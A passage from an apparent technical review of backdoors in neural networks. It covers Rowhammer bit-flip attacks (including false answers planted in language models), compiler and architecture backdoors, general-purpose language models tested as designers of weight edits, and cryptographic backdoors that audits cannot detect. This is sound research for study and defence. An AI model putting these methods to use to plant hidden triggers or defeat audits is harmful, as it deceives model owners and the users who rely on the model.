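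The 10% threshold is also less certain than the theorem behind it. The theorem applies only if L holds throughout the range of weight changes. Evans and Tanner estimated L from how the scores respond to tiny changes around the trained weights, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. For Phi-2, the same bound suggested that compression down to about rank 2,100 was safe for the inputs they considered. A less conservative approximation, which they describe as a measure of sensitivity and not a certificate, suggested a limit of about rank 1,900.

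A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the lead γ, because it has to come from the triggered image. The theory helps explain how gentle compression has to be, but an owner can't use it to certify a suspicious model against every possible trigger. A simpler precaution is to run all tests, including trigger inversion, on the compressed version, because the backdoor is inactive in the full-precision model.

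### Changing the graph or the compiler

Besides its weights, a model has a *computation graph*, which lists the operations to perform and their order. Some file formats store the graph together with the weights. An attacker can add a branch to the graph that checks for a trigger and replaces the output when it finds one. The original weights don't change, so someone who examines only those weights will miss the added branch.

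*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) showed that a backdoor in a network's architecture can survive complete retraining from scratch. The victim only has to reuse published code for the network. TrojAI treated architecture backdoors as a separate category from weight manipulation when it built models for testing detectors.

An owner can look for a graph edit by comparing the graph with the documented design, but this misses changes that the compiler makes later, when it turns the graph into a program for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that the compiler inserts. The data, weights and graph are all clean, so the owner has to examine the compiler or the compiled program. The owner could also compile the model with independent software and compare the two programs' outputs, but ordinary test inputs would be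 unlikely to trigger the backdoor.

### Changing the weights in memory

Before a model can run, the computer copies its weights from the file into memory. A program that edits this copy changes the model's answers without altering the file.

In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked out which weights such an attacker would need to change. They searched for the smallest change to the weights that would give chosen images new labels while a further set of images kept its correct labels. When they changed the label of one image and preserved those of 999 others, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 98.7% on handwritten digits and from 79.5% to 78.5% on small photographs. When they tried to change 16 labels and preserved only 34, accuracy fell to 29.7% and 18.3%. They could change only about ten labels at once, however many they attempted.

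A loss of 0.8 points is about 80 images in a test set of 10,000, which is a large loss for changing one answer compared with the single-neuron attack of Tyukin and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker could set any parameter to any valid value, and they did not report a physical attack on memory.

In 2020, Costales, Mao and colleagues described in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* how malicious software could overwrite a model's weights while the model is running. They calculated small sets of new weights for four models, including a detector of malicious PDF files and a network that steers a car. The attacker needs the model's weights and architecture and must already be able to run code on the victim's machine, with administrator rights if necessary.

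An attacker with that much control could do many other things, but Costales and colleagues argue that changing the model is attractive because investigators can eventually work out what malicious code does, but may never find out what altered weights were meant to do.

### From many bits to one

An attacker may be able to change weights without write permission by causing memory faults. Memory cells store each bit as a small electric charge, and accessing one row of cells very frequently can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, can flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Only some cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ between memory modules, so attacks that need many specific flips are hard to carry out.

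Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one. Their attack, OneFlip, had an average success rate of 99.6% on image classifiers and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 0.06 percentage points.

A single bit can make such a difference because of how computers store numbers. A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its remaining digits. Flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.75 into 1.5, and flipping another can turn it into about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would make the model unusable. Li and colleagues choose a weight in the last layer that one flip will increase moderately, then design a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding it.

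The attacker needs the model's weights and architecture, a few clean images, and a program running on the same machine as the model. In one example, flipping a single bit raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron outputs 0.1 for an ordinary image, so the flip adds only 0.075 to the score of the attacker's class. The trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, so the flip then adds 7.5.

OneFlip works on full-precision models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports a similar attack on quantized models, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no loss of accuracy on average.

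These figures describe what happens when exactly the intended bit flips. On real hardware, other bits often flip too. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, tested OneFlip on three memory modules using VGG-16, which was 93.3% accurate before the attack:

| Memory module | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| B | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| C | 70.1% | 66.7% |

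Any owner who monitored accuracy would notice losses this large. Roy and colleagues are promoting a rival attack, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in OneFlip. Their method, ROBBIN, accounts for all of a module's predictable flips when it designs the backdoor. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules. Accuracy stayed above 83%, but some models still dropped noticeably. A full-precision ResNet-20, for example, fell from 90% to about 85%.

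Part of ROBBIN's success comes from its trigger, an optimised patch that covers about a tenth of the image and can work as an adversarial example even when the network's weights are unaltered. Roy and colleagues tested a defence that keeps the weights out of vulnerable memory. It cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 49% on the full-precision ResNet-20 and from 95% to 62% on the quantized version. The lower figures are the success rates of the trigger alone.

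Language models are also vulnerable to bit flips, and earlier attacks mostly broke them or removed their safeguards. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. The method picks one bit at a time, balancing progress towards the false answer against damage to other answers. With fewer than 50 flips, it made models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families give the chosen wrong answers. In one example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president. As with OneFlip, the attacker needs the weights and access to the machine running the model.

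### Faults in graphics memory

Most of these studies concern a computer's main memory, but large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory. It reported eight flips on an Nvidia A6000 card, and a single flip could cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Unlike a hidden edit, that damage would be obvious, but the attack shows that one GPU user can alter another user's model. The attacker has to share the GPU with the victim.

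Tests produced no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, error correction can slow models by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, later used bit flips to gain wider privileges, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack could extend to control of the host computer. In August 2026, another team overcame error correction on four Nvidia workstation cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* explains that when three bits flip together, the correction can make the wrong repair and leave no sign of an error. The team found no flips in HBM, the memory in many data-centre GPUs, or in the newer GDDR7, but the article also cites a report that part of the attack can still work on A100 server cards.

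An edit in memory lasts only until the model reloads, so regular reloading limits how long an attack can continue. The edit leaves the saved file unchanged, so comparing the file with its fingerprint will show nothing wrong. An investigator who restarts the model to examine it destroys the evidence. To catch an attack in progress, the owner has to check the weights in memory.

### How much skill an attacker needs

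Designing an edit used to require expertise in neural networks. Wang, Lu and Li tested whether general-purpose language models could design one. They gave each of five models the weights of a trained network and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The language models could inspect and change the weights, but they had no examples from the task and could not run the network or calculate how its outputs respond to changes.

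The targets were a small digit classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the Qwen model that sorts news articles. All five editors planted a working backdoor in the digit classifier, with a success rate of 100% and no measurable loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, did so by changing six parameters. The other two targets were harder:

| Editor | ResNet-18: attack success rate | ResNet-18: accuracy | Qwen: attack success rate | Qwen: accuracy |
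|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1.29% | 91.96% | 0.94% | 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 90.53% | 100% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 83.54% | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 85.83% | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 69.47% | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.29% | 91.60% | 0.99% | 94.75% |

Ten of the 15 edited networks had a working backdoor. Three of those ten lost between 6 and 22 points of accuracy, so an owner would probably have noticed the drop. Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, and its edit to ResNet-18 lowered that network's accuracy by 1.4 points.

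These results do not show how often a new request would succeed, because Wang and colleagues evaluated only edited models that would load and had no complete record of attempts. Refusals and failures may therefore be missing. The largest model they targeted had about half a billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models.

Some attacks, such as the data-free edit of Cao and colleagues, already needed little effort once someone had written the software. A language model adds the ability to adapt an edit to a new network from a description in ordinary words. The attacker still needs write access to the weights, which the study assumes they have.

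### Demonstrations and real incidents

The best-known public demonstration is PoisonGPT (2023). Mithril Security, a French company, used ROME to make GPT-J claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to walk on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public repository, under a name that dropped one letter from EleutherAI, the developer of GPT-J. The company disclosed the edit and the upload to warn users about unverified models.

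Companies reported two related problems in 2024. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. This was sabotage by an insider, but not a hidden edit to a finished model. JFrog, a software security company, reported model files on Hugging Face that could run malicious code when a user loaded them. The danger came from code in the files, so the weights didn't need to be altered.

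It is uncertain whether anyone has used an edited model maliciously. The attack studies above are all demonstrations by researchers. The executive summary of IARPA's final report calls the threat real, but illustrates it with a hypothetical attack on an intrusion detection system and describes no actual case. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because well-made edits are hard to notice.

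## Could an edit be hidden from anyone who can only query the model?

The edits described so far passed particular tests, but a more determined auditor might have caught them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, an attacker can add to any classifier a backdoor that no black-box audit with realistic computing power can detect.

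Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests the model on past applications that the company has never seen, and the model does well. But the company has built in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few low-order digits, for instance in the requested amount. It sells this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. Ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits, so the bank's accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether any other test could.

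### What "undetectable" means

They define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first, Backdoor, produces a tampered model h̃ and a secret key. The second, Activate, takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly altered input x′ that gets the opposite answer. With the two answers written as +1 and −1, the requirements are

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x) and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ,

where γ limits the size of the alteration. The company in the example runs Backdoor once and Activate for each paying customer.

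Undetectability is a property of a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to train a clean model by the agreed method or to run Backdoor. The auditor may know both procedures in full, but not the key. In the black-box version of the game, the auditor sends the model as many inputs as time allows, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and then guesses whether the model is clean or tampered. The auditor's advantage is

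|P(says "tampered" when the model is tampered) − P(says "tampered" when it is clean)|.

An auditor's advantage is 0 if they guess at random and 1 if they are always right. The backdoor is undetectable if every auditor with a feasible amount of computing power has a negligible advantage.

"Feasible" has a technical meaning here. Cryptographic schemes have a security parameter n, roughly the length of the secret in bits. A task is computationally infeasible if every method whose running time grows like a fixed power of n (such as n² or n⁵) has at most a negligible chance of success. For example, a 128-bit secret has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Doubling the length of the secret roughly doubles the work of using it but squares the number of possible values.

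### A hidden checksum

The first construction uses a *checksum*, a simple calculation on the input whose result is compared with a secret value. The attacker divides the input's bits into n groups and picks one secret bit for each group. A group passes if its parity (1 if it contains an odd number of ones, 0 otherwise) equals its secret bit. If every group passes, the tampered network gives the answer encoded in one chosen bit of the input. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

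Suppose there are three groups, containing 0110, 1000 and 1111, and the secret bits are 1, 1 and 0. The parities are 0, 1 and 0, so only the first group fails. Changing its last bit gives 0111, and the whole input now passes. An attacker needs to change at most one bit per group, plus the bit that encodes the answer.

With 128 groups, the probability that any given input passes them all is 1 in 2¹²⁸. An auditor who sent a trillion queries would have less than a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of finding one that does. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because even an input that passes 127 groups gets the same answer as it would from the clean model, and the auditor never learns that the guess was close. Trigger inversion usually works by improving a pattern step by step, which it can't do without that feedback.

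The checksum defeats an auditor who can only send queries, without relying on any assumption about computationally hard problems. But its secret can leak in two ways. Anyone who reads the network can find the groups and the secret bits. Someone who knows only the groups can work out the secret bits by calculating the parities of a single triggered input, and can then trigger the backdoor with any other input. A customer of the profile-cleaning service could do this to set up a rival service. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, point out the same two flaws in an even simpler design, which looks for a fixed password in the input's least significant bits.

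### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature is a string of bits which shows that the holder of a secret signing key approved a particular message. The signer creates this key together with a verification key that can be public. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, but producing one requires the signing key. The proof needs a strong form of this security, in which forging a new valid signature is infeasible even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages.

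Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ long enough to hold a signature. If h is the original model, the tampered model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The network contains only the verification key. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs w and y with the signing key, and writes the signature into σ. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 input bits. The attacker needs no training data and can add the verification circuit to a finished model, so adding the backdoor is an edit in the sense used here.

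The two models can differ only on an input that contains a valid signature. Suppose an auditor had a feasible method for finding such an input. A forger who knew only the verification key could build the tampered model, run the auditor's method on it, and copy the signature from the input it found. That would be a forgery, which is infeasible by assumption, so the auditor's method can't exist. The argument still holds if the auditor has the original model and can query both, or has read the tampered network and knows the verification key. Reading the network may reveal the backdoor, but not an input that triggers it.

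The signature also makes the backdoor *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. A customer who copies the signature from a cleaned profile into a friend's application will fail, because the signature is valid only for the original content. The formal definition compares two attackers who lack the key. One has only the tampered model, and the other can also request triggered versions of any inputs. The second attacker must be at most negligibly more likely than the first to produce a new pair of similar inputs that the model classifies differently. The definition must be comparative because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker might find without using the backdoor.

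All of this depends on the signature scheme remaining secure. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Such discoveries are unlikely to help auditors who can only query the model. The construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker can choose one that nobody has broken. These auditors also wouldn't have the verification key, which a forger would normally need.

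### What a black-box audit can't establish

A model with a signature backdoor will pass any audit that uses a feasible number of queries almost exactly as often as the clean model will. A black-box audit therefore can't certify that a model has no backdoor.

The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness, which guarantee that no small change to an input will alter the answer. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. An attacker can add a signature backdoor to one of them, so that every input has a nearby version that the classifier gets wrong. A procedure that certified the clean classifier from its outputs alone would also wrongly certify the tampered one. That certificate is false only if it covers changes large enough to write in a signature. Defences that add noise to the input change the model's answers instead of certifying them, so they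 need separate treatment.

Privacy audits have the same problem. Differential privacy guarantees that a model reveals almost nothing about whether any one person's data were used in training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi et al., 2025) describes a model that behaves like a private one until it receives a signed input, when it returns the entire training dataset. The paper proposes checking the training instead of the finished model, using cryptographic proofs that keep the data secret. For a simple classifier trained on a dataset the size of MNIST, the check took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method.

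Rare triggers can hide harmful behaviour from auditors even without cryptography. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model whose harmful behaviour is rarer in testing than in use. Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs but 10% of inputs in use, and the model always does harm when triggered. After 100,000 random tests, any estimate of the rate of harm in use will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. More tests would eventually solve this problem. But Srivastava shows that with a cryptographic trigger, every input in use could set off the harmful behaviour while a feasible evaluation still found nothing.

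Black-box audits are still useful for measuring how a model treats ordinary inputs, because those inputs don't contain valid signatures and so don't trigger a signature backdoor. The backdoor matters when someone has a motive to sell or use the key, as the loan company does. To look for such a backdoor, an auditor needs the network itself or what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which includes source code and records of how the developer built the model.

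### Finding room for the signature

The proof requires an input with more than n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature in bits, and the attacker must be able to change those bits without anyone objecting. This makes the loan example less realistic than it looks. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 512 bits, but a loan amount of up to a million dollars, written to the nearest cent, holds only about 27. The attacker would have to spread the signature over many other fields or hide it in an attached document.

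Images can hide much more data. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so changing only the least significant bit of each value can hide 3,072 bits. Hiding data in text is harder because a word has no least significant bit to change unnoticed. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their backdoors to language models by assuming a method of steganography, which hides a message in text that still reads normally.

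### Signature backdoors in image classifiers

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a working version for images. They hid a short message and its signature in the least significant bits of pixels at fixed positions. A decoder reads those bits from each image and passes them to a verification program that runs beside the classifier. If the signature is valid, the program swaps two of the classifier's scores so that a wrong class comes first.

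They tested this on ResNet-18 networks with two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2. A Dilithium2 signature is 2,420 bytes long, too long for a CIFAR-10 image but not for an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels. The table gives the share of images that the models classified correctly:

| Images and scheme | Clean model | Signature in the wrong place | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ed25519 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
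| ImageNet, Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet, Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

Dilithium is the basis of ML-DSA, a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. A new quantum attack on related mathematical problems falls far short of breaking that standard, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers.

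A single wrong pixel stops the trigger from working, and Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit raw images that the system doesn't compress or resize before decoding. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make a signature backdoor less fragile.

The image version also lacks part of the original guarantee, because its signature covers only a short text and the image's true label, not the rest of the picture. Someone who obtained one triggered image could therefore copy the relevant low-order bits into other images, and the program would accept them. Also signing the remaining pixels, as the original construction does, would prevent this.

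Response time might also reveal the backdoor. The system has to check every image for a signature, and decoding a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify the image. The proof doesn't rule out detection by timing, because its formal game covers only the model's outputs. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect faster decoding to reduce it.

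Signatures can also serve as a watermark. In one test, the owner signed 100 images of handwritten digits and assigned each an arbitrary label. When an auditor supplied the valid signatures, the models gave all 100 assigned labels. Without them, the CIFAR-10 model gave 14% of the assigned labels, close to the 10% expected by chance, and the ImageNet model gave none. In a related test, 100 users received separate copies of a model, each with its own set of labels. Every copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other user's, so an owner could trace a leaked copy to the user who received it.

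Ngo and colleagues say that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, because the verification program is separate. But that separation also makes the watermark easy to remove, since a thief who has the model's files can delete the program and keep the classifier.

The bank could do the same with a backdoor if it had the full network and knew what to look for. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the verification circuit and accept that someone with the network may spot it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, call it easy to find. For some signature schemes, Goldwasser and colleagues can write the circuit as a four-layer network that runs beside the original. They expect this to look more natural than a general-purpose verification circuit, but they have no proof that it would go unnoticed. Their constructions for hiding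 a backdoor from someone who reads every weight work differently. A bank that found the circuit couldn't use it to make a trigger, but it could reject the model or remove the circuit.

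## Could an edit be hidden from someone who can read every weight?

An edit could be hidden in some kinds of network if the attacker controls the training. The case is much weaker for an edit to a network that is already trained. One paper offers a proof, but its tests of the attack use settings that the proof doesn't cover.

The test is the same guessing game used for black-box audits, except that the auditor now receives every weight. A signature backdoor fails this test because the auditor can see its verification circuit. The constructions below hide a secret pattern among numbers that look more or less random even in a clean network, without adding a visible new part.

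| Construction | What the attacker tampers with | Networks covered | What the hiding rests on | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | Random numbers drawn before training | One hidden layer, with only the output layer trained | Hard lattice problems | Can flip the answer to any input |
| Planted first layer | Random numbers drawn before training | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No assumption | Can make two different inputs give nearly the same output |
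| Sparse Backdoor | The last layers, after training | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | A hard statistical problem | Can send any image to a chosen class |
| Latent direction | A layer near the output, after training | Image classifiers | A conjecture | Can send images of one class to another |

### A key that reverses every feature

Training usually adjusts every layer. A cheaper method fills the hidden layer with random numbers, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. In the version called *random Fourier features*, each hidden unit computes

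cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a list of weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and b is a random number between 0 and 1. If the lists are the rows of a matrix G, the whole layer computes cos(2π(Gx + b)). The output layer takes a weighted sum of these features, and the sign of the sum is the answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues tamper only with how the lists are drawn. The attacker picks a secret key s and draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. The cosine repeats when ⟨g, x⟩ + b increases by 1 and changes sign when it increases by a half, so adding s to any input reverses the sign of every feature. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, the feature is 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 2.5, adding the key raises 0.1 to 2.6, and the feature becomes −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, whatever weights the output layer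 has learned.

The company in the loan example could therefore train the output layer honestly, even with a method designed to resist adversarial examples. The proof requires only that the weighted sum never be extremely close to zero, because ⟨g, s⟩ is not exactly a half-integer and the small errors can add up.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

The tampered lists fall into thin, evenly spaced bands along s, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". An auditor who measured along s would see the bands at once. Along a somewhat different direction, the bands overlap and blur into a smooth bell curve, so in most directions the lists look like ordinary Gaussian ones.

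The claim that no efficient method can find the bands rests on a problem called *Continuous Learning With Errors* (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and others introduced in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z). Each y is a list of Gaussian numbers. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

z = ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret, e is a small random error and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to tell which. Without the error and the "mod 1", this would be a set of linear equations that anyone could solve for s. Keeping only the lists whose z is close to ½ gives the banded distribution that the backdoor uses.

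Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum method for finding unusually short vectors in arbitrary integer lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on such vectors being hard to find. An auditor who could reliably detect the backdoor in large networks of this type would therefore disprove a widely studied assumption.

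The guarantee holds even if the auditor also receives the training data and the random numbers the company used. The company could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still have planted the key. To prevent this, the client has to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the company.

This key is easy to copy, unlike a signature. Anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get s and use it on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can both resist copying and stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

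They also sketch a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker draws the weights with slightly more variance along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then spreads out the numbers entering the ReLU units. Because ReLU cuts off only negative values, a wider spread raises the average output, which can push the total over the network's decision threshold.

### A working version

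The 2022 paper contained no code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the attack with standard Python numerical libraries. Their main test used 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key with ten non-zero entries. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

Adding the real key changed 86.9% of the answers, while adding a random key of the same kind changed 48.9%, about what you would expect from scrambling the features. The real key fell short of 100% because the program allowed ⟨g, s⟩ to miss a half-integer by up to 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.001, the real key changed at least 99.8% of the answers, and the random key still changed about half.

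Six statistical tests, three on the models' weights and three on their outputs, found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models. Results were similar in ten further settings, with keys that covered between 8% and 50% of the inputs.

These tests are a weak check on the claim of undetectability because none of them searches for banding along a hidden direction. The weight tests check whether individual weights follow a bell curve and whether any direction has unusually high variance. Banding along one hidden direction hardly affects either property, so the backdoor should pass even if a better method could find it.

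Collins and colleagues say they did not test how hard the underlying problem is. They used at most 128 inputs and a key with at most 40 non-zero entries, sizes they chose for convenience. The proof concerns what happens as these numbers grow, but CLWE may be easy at such small sizes. They also left out auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers, and didn't check whether the backdoor survives further training or noise added to the inputs.

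Repeated use might also expose the key. Every triggered input differs from its original by the same vector, so an owner who keeps logs might notice the same offset in many unrelated inputs. The proof doesn't cover this, because the auditor in the game examines the model but not logs of its use.

### Is the key worth hiding?

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key changes an input far less than an ordinary adversarial example has to. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone with the weights but not the key can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

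The proof that the backdoor is hidden is still valid, but the observation undermines the idea that the key gives its holder a special power over the model, since anyone with the file can do at least as well by calculation. The key would still be useful to someone without the file, such as a customer of the loan company, because it is a fixed offset that works on any input without further computation.

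Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the *strength* of a backdoor by comparing what the key holder can do with what the best efficient outsider can do. They count a backdoor as meaningful only if its strength is above 1, a requirement the 2022 key does not meet.

### A planted first layer

Their own construction applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A. A has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n, so the layer compresses n numbers into m. Engineers use such matrices because they shrink the data while roughly preserving distances between inputs.

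The attacker chooses a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws every row a of the matrix so that ⟨a, z⟩ is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x.

Each row needs only a slight change to make its dot product with the key zero. For example, the row (1.0, −0.4, 0.6, 0.2) and the key (1, 1, 1, −1) have the product 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1. Subtracting a quarter of the key from the row gives (0.75, −0.65, 0.35, 0.45), whose product with the key is zero. Each entry moved by 0.25. With n inputs, the typical shift is about 1/√n, which is about 0.04 for 784 inputs, while the entries have a typical size of 1.

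The change is also hard to notice because untampered random matrices have such keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of signs. The typical size of ⟨a, z⟩ is √n, and for small κ the chance that it is smaller than κ√n is roughly κ. With m independent rows, the expected number of lists that meet this limit for every row is about 2ⁿκᵐ, which is above 1 when κ is larger than about 2^(−n/m). In this range the attacker simply knows a key to a fairly normal matrix, so even an auditor who found a key couldn't conclude that anyone had planted it.

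The procedure favours some matrices, since one with twice as many possible keys is twice as likely to come up. Most of the proof shows that the number of keys varies little from one random matrix to another.

### The price of statistical hiding

The result is *statistical* undetectability, which doesn't depend on the limits of anyone's computer. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the total variation distance between the honest and tampered models, which is the largest advantage that any auditor could have, even with unlimited computing power. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

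distance ≤ √(m/n) and strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

Here β describes how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The bound on strength, unlike the bound on distance, relies on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard, because an outsider who could solve them might find a key.

The proof places three constraints on the network:

- The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that compresses its input and stays fixed during training.
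- The later layers must not stretch or shrink any distance beyond set limits.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

The second constraint rules out most classifiers. An ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the distance between two negative numbers disappears. A "leaky" ReLU avoids this by multiplying negative numbers by a small constant instead. But a classifier also has to reduce its features to a few class scores, which can make distances vanish too. The researchers therefore demonstrated the attack on a network that outputs feature vectors instead of classes.

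An auditor can come close to the best possible test by simply adding up the squares of the matrix's entries. Each tampered row has almost no component along z, so the sum of its squared entries is lower by about 1 on average. For the whole matrix, the expected sum is mn − m instead of mn, and the sum typically varies by about √(2mn) by chance. The auditor's advantage is therefore of order √(m/n), which matches the upper limit apart from the logarithmic factor.

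The demonstration used small images of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. The expected sum drops from 200,704 to 200,448, but chance moves it by about 634. An auditor who checked this sum would guess correctly about 58% of the time, an advantage of about 0.16, so the check is poor evidence about one model. But if a supplier had planted separate keys in 100 such models, the total shortfall would be about four times the typical chance variation, and the auditor could be fairly confident that they had been tampered with.

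To keep this test's advantage below 0.01, the number of input values n has to be about 800 times the number of first-layer outputs m. The first layer would have to compress a 784-pixel image into a single number. A 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the first layer could output 189 numbers, which is still severe compression.

The strength guarantee is also weak at the size of the demonstration. With n/m at about 3, 2^(n/m) is 8.4 and √(nm) is 448, so the formula gives a value well below 1 even before dividing by β. The guarantee is strong only with much greater compression.

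In a separate experiment on single matrices with 100 columns, the keys that Bogdanov and colleagues planted gave outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best that three search methods could find. A fourth method, which searches for short lattice vectors, can recover keys that are too strong, but it failed on weaker ones in tests with up to 50 columns. The researchers acknowledge that keys as strong as the ones they planted go beyond what statistical hiding allows, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could detect them. It is an open question whether an auditor with realistic computing power could.

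Unlike the other backdoors in this section, the key keeps the output nearly fixed when the input changes, whereas a loan applicant would want the output to change. An attacker could use it to make a matching system treat two different images as the same. A developer could use it to prove ownership by revealing a z for which the network gives nearly identical outputs on two different inputs, which takes only two queries to check.

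### Sparse Backdoor: an edit after training

Random Fourier features and the planted first layer both require the attacker to control the random numbers used in training. Sparse Backdoor, the attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), instead starts with a trained image classifier, such as a public model that someone downloads, alters and reposts. It changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn an image's feature vector into class scores.

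Each class has its own list of weights w in the last layer. The attack replaces w with

w + η + ξs.

Here s is a secret direction in the latent space, the same for every class, and ξ is a random number that differs between classes. η is independent Gaussian noise added to every entry to disguise the rest of the change. The attacker's target class gets the largest positive ξ. If the classifier has more than one fully connected layer, similar changes to the earlier ones carry the signal forward.

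The trigger is a faint pattern spread across the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 24 out of 255. The attacker optimises it to move the image's feature vector along s, which raises the chosen class's score more than any other. An ordinary image's feature vector should have only a small component along s, so the edit should affect its scores much less.

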